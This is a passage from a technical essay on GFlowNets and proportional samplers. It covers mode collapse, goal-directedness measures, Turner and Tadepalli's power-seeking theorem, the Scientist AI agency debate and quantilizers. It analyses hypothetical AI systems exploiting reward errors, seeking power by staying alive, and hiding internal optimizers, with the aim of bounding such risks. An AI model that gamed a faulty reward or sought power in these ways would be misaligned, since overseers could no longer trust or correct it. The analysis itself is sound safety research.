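| Subtrajectory balance | 309.53 | 537.09 | 0.980 |
| Trajectory balance | 310.47 | 310.51 | 0.006 |
| Ent-PPO, two passes | 310.47 | 310.50 | 0.013 |

An error of 0.98 means that nearly all the spins in nearly all the samples point the same way. The samplers trained with detailed balance and subtrajectory balance have lost half of the target, yet their lower bounds are less than 1 nat below the best ones. This small gap is expected. A sampler that covers a share p of the target perfectly and ignores the rest has KL(sampler‖target) = ln(1/p), so one that loses one of two equal halves has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The entropy-regularized objective uses this divergence, so it only weakly penalizes missing the other half. The loss is obvious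 from the upper bound, which is more than 200 nats too high.

The same pattern appeared on a task that builds larger molecules atom by atom and bond by bond. Trajectory balance and VarGrad matched Ent-PPO on the lower bound, but their upper estimates suggested that they had missed whole groups of molecules. These estimates use a fixed set of known molecules, so they measure coverage of that set only. No GFlowNet loss is consistently the weakest. Detailed balance did best on some of the evolutionary trees but missed half of the Ising model's distribution, while trajectory balance did well on the Ising model but seems to have missed groups of molecules here.

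### How a sampler gets stuck

Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026) show how this happens with a chain of 100 states in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*. At each state the sampler can stop or move on. The first and last states have a reward of 101 and the others have a reward of 1, so an exact sampler would stop at the first state 34% of the time. An untrained sampler that moves on with probability 1/2 would reach the far end about once in 10^30 tries. Early training lowers that chance further, because the sampler finds the high-reward first state and learns to stop there more often. When the sampler was trained with trajectory balance on its own routes, it found the far end only after about 190,000 tries.

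Their remedy is to train a second GFlowNet whose reward is the original reward plus a multiple of the first one's training loss. It looks for routes that the first sampler predicts badly, and the first sampler then trains on a mixture of these routes and its own. They tested this on grids after 10,000 sampled routes. Their published errors are very small numbers, apparently averaged over all the cells, as in Tiapkin and colleagues' grid experiments. If so, they correspond to these total variation distances:

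| Grid | Trajectory balance on its own routes | With the second GFlowNet | A perfect sampler of one corner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

On three of these grids, ordinary training did exactly as badly as a sampler that had learned only one corner. Once a sampler had found all the corners, Malek and colleagues could remove the second GFlowNet without making the sampler worse. Ordinary training therefore failed because the sampler hadn't visited enough of the grid, not because the objective was flawed.

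### When is a small training loss good news?

A sampler that trains only on its own routes can have a small loss while missing most of the target, because it never measures its error on the routes it doesn't take. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, turn this into a theorem. For trajectory balance, they take the loss to be half the average squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the balance equation. They prove that

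KL(sampler‖target) + KL(target‖sampler) ≤ 2 √(2 · C · loss),

where both divergences are over finished objects. The coverage factor C compares the training data with the routes that the sampler takes too often or too rarely. It is large if such routes are scarce in the data, and infinite if some are absent.

Suppose the two sides of the equation typically differ by about 10%, which gives a loss of 0.005. With C = 1, the two divergences add up to at most 0.2 nats. With C = 100, the bound rises to 2 nats, which allows serious errors. For the chain, C is infinite until the training data include a route to the far end, so before that the theorem guarantees nothing, however small the loss.

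Training can also stop making progress before the loss is small. A neural network shares its parameters among many states, so there may be errors that no small change in the parameters would reduce. Hu and colleagues prove that models with a separate parameter for each flow or probability don't have this problem. For other models, they show that the expected loss approaches a floor set by these errors, and that the excess above it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. The proof assumes good coverage throughout training and training data that don't shift too quickly as the sampler changes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet verified these conditions for neural networks in practice.

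### When the target itself has one peak

The objective of the 2021 PPO baseline favoured a single object, so better coverage would not have solved the problem. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the same thing happens with language models, because at the settings developers usually choose, the optimal distribution itself has one peak.

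The formula for the Boltzmann policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has two good answers that the pretrained model gives equally often, and a reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.8. With a KL weight of T = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second. With T = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000. A developer who saw only the first answer might blame poor exploration, but a more thorough search would lead to the same result.

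Equal scores don't solve the problem either. If a verifier gives both answers a score of 1 and the pretrained model is 100 times as likely to produce the first, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every temperature. At T = 0.01, the developer would have to add T ln 100, or about 0.046, to the second answer's score to make the two equally likely. This small bonus is enough because the KL penalty is weak. Only answers known to be good should get the bonus, since otherwise it would also promote rare bad ones.

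Some researchers have instead applied GFlowNet training to language models. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) fits the model's distribution to one defined by the exponential of the reward and learns the normalizing constant, much as trajectory balance does. The model can generate each text by only one route, so the reward needs no correction for multiple routes. With the same base distribution, reward and temperature, the optimum is the same as in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Switching to a flow loss may therefore help a model reach a target that already has several peaks, but adding peaks to the target requires changing the reward, the base distribution or the temperature.

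## Does the equivalence show that a proportional sampler is pursuing a goal?

The equivalence does not show that a proportional sampler is pursuing a goal, because by the same mathematics the distribution of a fair die's rolls is also the exact optimum of an objective. Whether a sampler pursues a goal depends on facts that the equivalence leaves out, most importantly whether its choices would change if their consequences changed.

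There are also good reasons to think a proportional sampler is pursuing a goal. It is the only policy that maximizes average log-reward plus entropy. Developers can train one with ordinary reinforcement learning, as long as they correct the reward for the number of routes to each object. If they swap the rewards of two options and retrain, the two probabilities swap too, so the policy tracks changes in the reward. Most people would say such a system is trying to get reward.

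### Every distribution is the optimum of something

Take any distribution p that gives every option some probability, and let p(x) itself be the reward. These rewards already add up to one, so Z = 1, and the variational proof gives

E_π[ln p] + H(π) = −KL(π‖p).

The policy p scores zero and every other policy scores less. For a fair die, the log-reward of every face is ln(1/6), and throwing the die is the optimal policy. A weather model that simulates rain in 30% of its runs is optimal when the reward is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather. This optimality doesn't show that the die has a goal of landing evenly or that the model has a goal of making the chance of rain 30%.

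One could fairly object that we read the die's reward off the behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas a chemist's reward comes from a docking simulation and exists before the sampler does. But this objection doesn't apply to a gas. Air molecules in a tall sealed tube settle at heights with probabilities proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), so their distribution minimizes free energy exactly. If we put the tube in a centrifuge, the molecules spread out again to match the new energies, which play the role of the reward, without pursuing any goal.

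The training method doesn't settle whether the sampler is pursuing a goal either. The same probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 can come from soft Q-learning, a GFlowNet loss, or a few lines of code that add up three rewards and draw a random number.

### A second objective with the same optimum

Even when the reward comes first, the sampler's behaviour doesn't reveal what it is optimizing. Let w(x) = π(x)/μ(x) be the density ratio, and let m be the mean of R under the base distribution μ. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the mean squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

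χ²(π, μ) = E_μ[(w − 1)²].

Now consider an objective that adds up the reward itself, without a logarithm, and subtracts a penalty for this divergence:

K(π) = E_π[R] − (m/2) · χ²(π, μ).

Write w* = R/m, which is the density ratio of a policy with probabilities proportional to μ(x)R(x). Averaging R under π is the same as averaging wR under μ, so E_π[R] = m · E_μ[w w*]. Since w averages 1 under μ, the divergence equals E_μ[w²] − 1. Substituting both and completing the square gives

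K(π) = (m/2) · (1 + E_μ[w*²]) − (m/2) · E_μ[(w − w*)²].

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when w = w*. If μ is uniform, w* is R(x)/Z, the proportional sampler. The same policy therefore maximizes two quite different objectives.

For rewards of 1, 2 and 7, m is 10/3 and the scores are:

| Policy | Average log-reward plus entropy | Average reward minus (m/2)·χ² |
|---|---|---|
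| Proportional sampler | 2.303 | 4.367 |
| Uniform | 1.978 | 3.333 |
| Maximizer | 1.946 | 3.667 |

The objectives have the same best policy but rank the others differently. Always picking the top option is slightly worse than ignoring the rewards under the objective with the logarithm, but clearly better under the one with the χ² penalty.

The disagreement matters when something keeps the system from its optimum. Suppose a safety rule forbids picking the third option more than half the time. The best permitted policy under the entropy objective is 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which keeps the first two options in their old ratio. Under the χ² objective it is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, because the probability removed from the third option is split equally between the other two. The objectives also respond differently to a shift in rewards. If we add 10 to every reward and leave the penalty weight at 5/3, the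 χ² optimum stays the same but the entropy optimum becomes much flatter.

Every smooth, strictly convex function f gives such an objective, because the policy with density ratio w* maximizes E_π[f′(w*)] − E_μ[f(w)]. Taking f(w) = w ln w gives the KL version, apart from a constant, and f(w) = (m/2)(w − 1)² gives the χ² version. Ortega's result about posteriors left only the absolute level of the rewards undetermined because it assumed a KL penalty. If we don't know the penalty either, we can't tell from the policy whether the system is adding up R, ln R or some other function of R.

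### Scoring a system by how well a goal predicts it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

To calculate it, they start with a utility function that the system might be optimizing. For each average utility that some policy could reach, they find the highest-entropy policy that reaches it. In a single choice, these are the Boltzmann policies at every temperature, including negative ones, which favour low utility. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices. MEG is the expected log-probability that this policy gives those choices, minus what a uniform guess would give.

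The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting Boltzmann policy also does so 80% of the time. That policy gives the mouse's actions an expected log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because a policy that reliably minimizes a utility is as predictable as one that maximizes it.

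MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy scores zero, that rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. The fair die therefore scores zero, and so does the weather model when the utility is rain.

The proportional sampler with rewards 1, 2 and 7 is itself a Boltzmann policy with utility ln R, so using that utility predicts it perfectly. Its score is its KL divergence from the uniform policy, 0.297, while a maximizer scores 1.10. If we use R as the utility, the best-fitting Boltzmann policy has probabilities 0.126, 0.168 and 0.705, and the score is 0.291. The two scores are so close that the measure barely distinguishes the utilities. The measure also assumes that imperfect pursuit of a goal looks like a Boltzmann policy, so a good fit can't be independent evidence that Boltzmann policies pursue goals.

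A loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time scores 0.294 for the utility ln p. This is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues recognize it and respond by defining utilities over variables other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

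This works for the die if the goal also changes. Suppose a casino draws a new winning number before each throw. The loaded die matches it one time in six, like any other die, and its score for winning is zero. But if someone shuffles the rewards 1, 2 and 7 among the three options before each draw, and the sampler reads the new rewards, it still scores 0.297.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region, and the optimal policy scored lower for the true reward. More policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of purpose. When an algorithm searched for the utility that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent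 always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable.

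Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective, and that it captures only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples seem weak to me. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. But MEG gives every policy there a score of zero, and they acknowledge that the theorem about unaffected utilities may cover such cases. Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. The near-tie between R and ln R is an example of the same ambiguity.

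Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify goals from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can implement one goal, though they allow that their choice of classifier may explain the result. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes activations instead of weights and adds behavioural tests, such as changing a grid in ways that leave the task equally hard. The agent's performance was robust to those changes, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it.

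A system may also fall short of a goal because it can't do better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully models use their capabilities towards a given goal. A similar measure gives our sampler a middling score. The sampler has the exact rewards and could pick the option with reward 7 every time, but its average reward of 5.4 is only 56% of the way from that of a random choice to that of the best one.

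### What follows from moving the reward

Moving the reward is also the central idea of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which studies rules that turn a parameter, such as a utility function, into a choice. In the main example, Pac-Man can go left and die immediately, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. A rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever the utilities make death more likely than survival, a fixed swap of utilities makes survival more likely.

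Death's utility can be swapped with that of either fruit, so every assignment of utilities that favours death corresponds to at least two rearrangements that favour survival. The theorem generalizes this. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Staying alive keeps more outcomes available, and Turner and Tadepalli count keeping options open as a form of seeking power.

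The table shows the probability of survival for each way of assigning rewards of 1, 2 and 7 to death and the two fruits.

| Decision rule | Death has reward 1 | Death has reward 2 | Death has reward 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Proportional sampler | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Uniform choice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sampler with 98% of μ on death | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

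The first four rules must have the same average because they treat outcomes differently only through their rewards. They tend towards survival because two of the three outcomes involve it, and a uniform random choice has the same tendency. So we can't use the theorem to identify which rules belong to goal-seekers. The spread across a row is more informative. As the rewards change, the maximizer's probability of survival ranges from 0 to 1 and the sampler's from 0.3 to 0.9, while the random chooser's stays the same.

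Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for maximizing and minimizing expected utility, for Boltzmann policies at any positive temperature, and for picking the best of k random draws. They also prove it for satisficing, which chooses at random among options above a threshold, and for quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of a base distribution ranked by utility. A more general theorem covers every rule whose probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. This includes the proportional sampler, as well as history weighting if we count exp(return/T) as the utility.

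The theorem needs a finite set of options, and the swaps that match the smaller set with its copies must leave the whole set of options unchanged. The base distribution also has to be uniform, both for quantilizers and for the samplers in this report. In the last row of the table, death is more likely however we assign the rewards, because the base distribution strongly favours it. A low temperature counteracts this. With the rewards raised to the fourth power, survival is again more likely in four of the six arrangements. "Most" in the theorem refers to rearrangements of a utility function, and developers don't choose rewards by rearranging one at random.

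A trained system also has to be able to reach an outcome before anyone can redirect it there. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward can send it to another room. Likewise, changing the reward can't send a GFlowNet to the far end of its chain if it has never found that end. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since people can direct an algorithm that can learn many tasks toward many outcomes. They add that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will keep optimizing that reward in new situations.

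They also distinguish between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. A system that samples whole plans and carries them out is like the second driver. It may choose its plan at random, but it then needs as much competence to complete that plan as a maximizer would, and it has the same reasons to deal with obstacles.

### Optimization with a cost of deliberation

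Economists and psychologists used these formulas before machine learning did. Duncan Luce, in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), assumed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose options in proportion to their weights, which is proportional sampling. Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull, in *Probabilistic choice and bounded rationality* (2002), derived the Boltzmann form by assuming that a decision-maker has to make an effort to control which option comes out. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013), interpreted the KL divergence as the information that a decision-maker has to process to move from a default policy to a better one, and T as the weight given to that information relative to reward.

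On this reading, the sampler is pursuing log-reward, but only as far as the gain justifies the effort. Suppose the default is uniform, the rewards are 1, 2 and 7, and deliberation carries a penalty of 1 per nat. Moving from the default to the proportional sampler raises the average log-reward by 0.62 and incurs a penalty of 0.30. Always picking the best option would raise it by 1.07 but incur a penalty of 1.10, so the extra deliberation would add more penalty than log-reward.

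If this reading is right, we could distinguish such an agent from a sampler that currently behaves identically by giving both faster computers. As thinking takes fewer resources, T falls and the agent approaches a maximizer. A sampler that draws theories from a posterior should instead get closer to the correct probabilities. If the best theory has a posterior probability of 70%, the sampler should keep drawing that theory 70% of the time.

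Entropy is also an odd sort of goal. If two options both have a reward of 1, always choosing either one scores zero on the entropy objective, while tossing a coin between them scores ln 2. Someone who cared only about the outcome would be indifferent. Ortega makes the general point in his 2026 notes that, with an information cost, preferences over random policies are no longer simple averages of preferences over their outcomes, unless we count the effort of deciding as part of the outcome.

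Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that under Luce's rule, adding a near-duplicate of an option makes the pair more likely to be chosen than the original was alone. If we list the option with reward 7 twice, the sampler picks one of the copies 82% of the time instead of 70%. An agent that wanted a particular outcome would have no reason to pursue it harder because it was listed twice. A base distribution that divides its weight between the copies removes the effect, much as the backward policy does for objects that can be reached by several routes.

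### Is Scientist AI an agent?

The case for Scientist AI rests partly on a 2025 claim by Bengio and colleagues that a system trained only to explain events is not an agent.

Critics replied that this draws too sharp a line. If someone trains a classifier to grade chess moves and somebody always plays the move with the top grade, the classifier plays chess without any change to the network. If a user asks a model for the steps that would cure a disease and then follows them, or asks for a robot's code and installs it, the user and the model together act on the world. Some critics added that a capable enough model would form hypotheses about itself, and that the best answer to a hard question might include building an agent.

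The best defence I know of is to test whether a system changes its answers when we change what we do with them. An agent is dangerous because its outputs depend on what they will bring about, so it would change its answers to get the same result. A truthful predictor would give the same answers, so the result would change. By this standard, the move-grader is harmless in a way that a player trained to win against a particular opponent may not be. If we announced that we would always play the move with the lowest grade, an honest grader would still give good moves high grades and lose, while a system trying to win would reverse its grades.

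Defenders also describe a spectrum, on which a system is more likely to become an agent if its training rewards outcomes, if those outcomes come long after the action, and if the action affects them through much of the world. Training a system on a company's share price over several years would be near the agentic end, and fitting a fixed dataset would be near the other. One critic argued that agency is useful for most hard tasks. A less agentic method might then need much more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation might make the system agentic after all, though nobody seems to have measured whether it would.

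Bengio and colleagues (2026) address several of these worries, including that a system trained to predict well could learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that their rule against training on consequences removes any incentive to do so. Under this rule, developers may add later observations to the data for a future Predictor, but they may not use them to choose between candidate Predictors, even between checkpoints of one training run. The rule is demanding, since a company would break it by keeping whichever version its customers liked best.

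Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder, because accuracy alone may not determine which forecast to give. Suppose that forecasting a bank run would cause one, and forecasting calm would prevent it. Either forecast would then be accurate. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each forecast, which is a question with a definite answer. Ordinary code outside the network still has to choose which forecast to release, and it does so using criteria that people can inspect.

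They also consider whether training might accidentally produce a hidden optimizer, and rely on their argument that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They concede that a network may have internal representations it can't express in words, and that their methods don't fully solve the problem of finding out what such a network has learned.

The two sides disagree less on the critics' main point than it first appears. The 2026 guarantees apply only to the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of agents built on top of it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the intended design, in which an outer program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor estimates what those actions would do. Nobody disputes that the outer program is an agent.

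### Explanations and actions

Sampling explanations differs from sampling actions in what R measures. Suppose the weights 1, 2 and 7 belong to three theories about why a bridge collapsed. New evidence would change these weights, but an offer of money for blaming the steel would not. If the weights instead belong to three public statements and R measures how much money each would bring in, the offer does change them. The second sampler's choices depend on their consequences, and in that sense it pursues a goal, though less consistently than a maximizer, which would always choose the statement with the highest reward.

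The first kind of sampler is easy to turn into the second. Someone can ask a posterior sampler what people probably did, given that a company's profits tripled, and then do whatever it draws. The answers may be accurate explanations of an imagined success, but acting on them is the conditioning on success that Levine warned about, and it has the same bias toward lucky gambles. The sampler was never trained with a reward for profit, so the goal comes from the question and the decision to act on the answer.

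## Is a proportional sampler a kind of quantilizer?

A proportional sampler is equivalent to a quantilizer that picks its strictness at random each time, so it has the same kind of guarantee. But a quantilizer's designer sets the strength of the guarantee in advance, while the sampler's depends on the ratio of the largest reward to the average. A single faulty reward can therefore make the sampler's guarantee nearly worthless.

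Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer takes a base distribution μ, such as the distribution of actions a person would be likely to take, and a utility for each option. It ranks the options by utility, keeps the top fraction q of μ's probability, and samples from that fraction in proportion to μ. Every option above the cutoff becomes 1/q times as likely as under μ, and every option below it gets zero probability. An option that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies μ, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer over the options that μ can produce.

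Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 plans that are equally likely under the base distribution. The 899 mediocre plans each have a reward of 1, the 100 good plans each have a reward of 5, and the last plan gets a reward of 1,000 by exploiting an error in the reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the exploit and 99 of the good plans, then picks one of them at random. It therefore chooses the exploit 1% of the time, ten times as often as the base distribution does.

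The guarantee follows from the limit on each option's probability. Let h(x) be the harm that option x does, which can be zero but not negative. Since the quantilizer's probability Q(x) is at most μ(x)/q,

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ Σ μ(x) h(x)/q = E_μ[h]/q.

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution, whatever the harm is and however badly the utility describes it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this limit as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

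The bound is easier to see if the quantilizer draws plans from the base distribution one at a time and accepts the first that falls in the top tenth. This takes ten draws on average. Carrying out every plan drawn would therefore do ten times the expected harm of a single draw, and the accepted plan can't do more harm than all of them together.

The announcement also responds to an old objection to systems that aim for "good enough", which is that they might build a maximizer, since a maximizer is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building one is rare under the base distribution.

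### A maximizer with a cap

Like the proportional sampler, the quantilizer is the exact optimum of something. Among all policies whose density ratio π(x)/μ(x) never exceeds 1/q, it has the highest expected utility. To prove this, let t be the utility at the cutoff and let π be any other policy that respects the cap. Consider the sum

Σ (Q(x) − π(x)) · (U(x) − t).

Above the cutoff, U(x) − t is positive and Q(x) equals the cap, so π(x) can't exceed Q(x). Below the cutoff, U(x) − t is negative and Q(x) is zero, so π(x) can't be lower than Q(x). No term (Q(x) − π(x))(U(x) − t) is negative, so neither is the sum. The terms in t cancel because each policy's probabilities add up to one, which leaves E_Q[U] ≥ E_π[U].

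The cap is also necessary for the guarantee. If an option's density ratio exceeds 1/q and all the harm comes from that option, expected harm is multiplied by that ratio, which breaks the bound. A policy's largest density ratio is therefore the largest factor by which it could multiply expected harm, and for any given limit on that factor, the quantilizer gets the most utility. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, a short introduction for forum readers, considers this optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work. The general idea of staying close to a safe policy is already common in the training of language models.

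So a quantilizer also maximizes a quantity. Its safety comes from the constraint on the density ratio, and we can ask how tightly the proportional sampler constrains that ratio.

### The sampler's effective q

As in the χ² objective, the sampler's density ratio is R(x)/m, where m is the average reward under μ. The ratio is largest for the option with the highest reward, R_max, so the sampler obeys a cap with

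q = m/R_max.

For rewards of 1, 2 and 7 and a uniform base, m is 10/3 and q is 0.476. Proportional sampling makes no option more than 2.1 times as likely as it is under the base, so expected harm is at most 2.1 times as high. A quantilizer with the same q would pick the three options with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The quantilizer has the same worst-case guarantee and a higher average reward, 5.5 compared with 5.4. The proportional sampler has more entropy, so someone who wants variety might prefer it.

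For the 1,000 plans, m is 2.399 and R_max is 1,000, so q is 0.0024. The sampler can multiply harm by 417, and does if the exploit is the only harmful plan. It picks the exploit 41.7% of the time, the good plans 20.8% and the mediocre ones 37.5%.

A low q also means that the simplest way to run the sampler takes many draws. This method draws plans from the base distribution and accepts each with probability R(x)/R_max, so on average it accepts a fraction m/R_max of them, which is the effective q. In the example, it takes 417 draws on average to get one plan, compared with 10 for the quantilizer.

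The worst case assumes that the harm falls on the option with the highest reward. For any particular kind of harm, there is an exact formula:

E_π[h] = E_μ[h · R/m] = E_μ[h] + Cov_μ(h, R)/m.

The second step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that R/m averages 1 under μ. The sampler does more harm than the base distribution if harmful options tend to have high rewards, and less if they tend to have low rewards. If the exploit has a harm of 1 and every other plan has a harm of 0, base harm is 0.001 and the covariance term adds 0.416. If one of the mediocre plans is the harmful one instead, the covariance is negative and expected harm falls from 0.001 to 0.0004.

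The biologist George Price published the same identity in 1970 as an account of natural selection, with fitness in place of reward. The identity gives more reason for optimism about the sampler than the cap does, because a reward that is mostly right will often be low for harmful options. But a designer can't calculate the covariance without knowing which options are harmful, whereas the quantilizer's bound holds without that knowledge.

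A designer can bound the density ratio in advance by limiting the rewards. If every reward lies between 1 and 10 and T = 1, the average reward is at least 1, so the ratio can't exceed 10. Setting T = 1/4 raises the rewards to the fourth power, which increases the bound to 10,000.

### A quantilizer with a random q

The effective q gives the sampler's worst case, but the sampler can also be written as a random mixture of quantilizers. Suppose we draw a threshold t at random, then sample from the base distribution restricted to options with a reward above t. For any fixed t, this is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution above the threshold. If the probability density of t is that share divided by m, for t between 0 and R_max, the result is exactly the proportional sampler. Restricting the base distribution divides by the same share, which cancels the share in the density.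 An option x therefore gets probability μ(x)/m for each unit of threshold below its reward, which adds up to μ(x)R(x)/m.

In the example only three distinct quantilizers are possible:

| Threshold | What passes | q | How often the sampler uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | All 1,000 plans | 1 | 41.7% |
| 1 to 5 | The good plans and the exploit | 0.101 | 16.8% |
| 5 to 1,000 | The exploit only | 0.001 | 41.5% |

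So about five times in six, the sampler either copies the base distribution or maximizes. In the remaining sixth, it excludes the mediocre plans without concentrating on the top one, as the 10% quantilizer always does. The split is this uneven because the exploit's reward is so large that most of the range from 0 to 1,000 lies above every honest plan's reward.

Every policy whose density ratio rises with reward is also a mixture of quantilizers, including Boltzmann policies at any temperature. The commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests drawing N options and keeping the best as a simple substitute for a quantilizer. This method is another such mixture, and its density ratio can't exceed N, because N draws are at most N times as likely as one draw to include any given option. With ten draws, it picks the exploit just under 1% of the time, but picks a mediocre plan 34% of the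 time because none of the draws is better.

### Equal divergence, unequal risk

The sampler and the 10% quantilizer have almost the same KL divergence from the base distribution, 2.34 and 2.30 nats, but the sampler is about 42 times as likely to choose the exploit. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so many small ratios can offset a few very large ones. The quantilizer's ratio is 10 for every plan it can choose. The sampler's ratio is 417 for the exploit, 2.1 for a good plan and 0.4 for a mediocre one.

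How much this matters depends on the exploit's true value. In the next table, each other plan's true value equals its reward, while the exploit's is either 0 or −1,000.

| Policy | Probability of the exploit | Average worth if the exploit is worth 0 | Average worth if it is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 4.95 | −5.05 |
| Proportional sampler | 41.7% | 1.42 | −415 |
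| Maximizer | 100% | 0 | −1,000 |

If the exploit is merely worthless, the quantilizer does far better than the others, and the sampler gains almost nothing over the base distribution. If the exploit is disastrous, the quantilizer limits the damage but still does worse than the base distribution, and no value of q below 1 would make it do better. The guarantee only limits risk relative to the base distribution, and ten times a small risk of disaster may be too much.

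Neither formula depends on whether a high reward comes from an exploit or a breakthrough. If the plan with a reward of 1,000 really is that good, the sampler picks it 41.7% of the time, while the quantilizer usually picks another plan. A designer who chooses the quantilizer is betting that rewards far above the rest are more often errors than signs of a better plan.

### What each rule ignores

Capping the exploit's reward at 5, the level of the good plans, reduces the sampler's probability of choosing it to 0.36%. Adding 1,000 to every reward instead lowers the probability further, to 0.2%, even though the exploit's lead in points is unchanged. Either change barely affects the 10% quantilizer. The following table also includes a Boltzmann policy that uses R itself as its utility, with weights exp(R/T) and T = 200.

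| Change to the rewards | Proportional sampler | Boltzmann policy in R | 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 12.9% | 1% |
| Double every reward | 41.7% | 95.6% | 1% |
| Add 1,000 to every reward | 0.2% | 12.9% | 1% |
| Cap the exploit at 5 | 0.36% | 0.10% | about 1% |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the proportional sampler's policy, but adding a constant does. The exploit originally has 1,000 times the reward of a mediocre plan. Adding 1,000 to every reward makes them 2,000 and 1,001, a ratio of about 2. This protects against the exploit only by making the policy almost uniform. The sampler now picks a good plan 10.03% of the time, compared with 10% for the base distribution.

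Unlike a proportional sampler, the Boltzmann policy stays the same when a constant is added to every utility, because this multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling the utilities does change the policy, with the same effect as halving the temperature. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the options, so any change to the utilities that preserves their order leaves its choices the same.

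The choice between the two rules should depend on the score. Proportional sampling makes sense if the score has a natural zero, as a probability or a count of surviving cells does. Reward models trained on people's comparisons between texts usually have no natural zero, because only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Sampling in proportion to such a score would be arbitrary, and impossible if the score were negative. A quantilizer still works if people can only say which of two plans is better.

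In exchange, a quantilizer discards information by treating every plan above the cutoff alike, even when people have good reason to trust a large difference in score. It also depends heavily on how the base distribution divides its probability. If someone adds 900 trivial variations of the mediocre plans, each as likely as the original plans, the top tenth grows from 100 to 190 plans and has to include 89 mediocre ones.

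### When the quantilizer's own guarantee fails

The proof requires that harm never be negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. He splits the true value of an option into the reward that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the hidden part averages at least −k under it. If no option's hidden part exceeds some number c, the true value that a quantilizer achieves is at least

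E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

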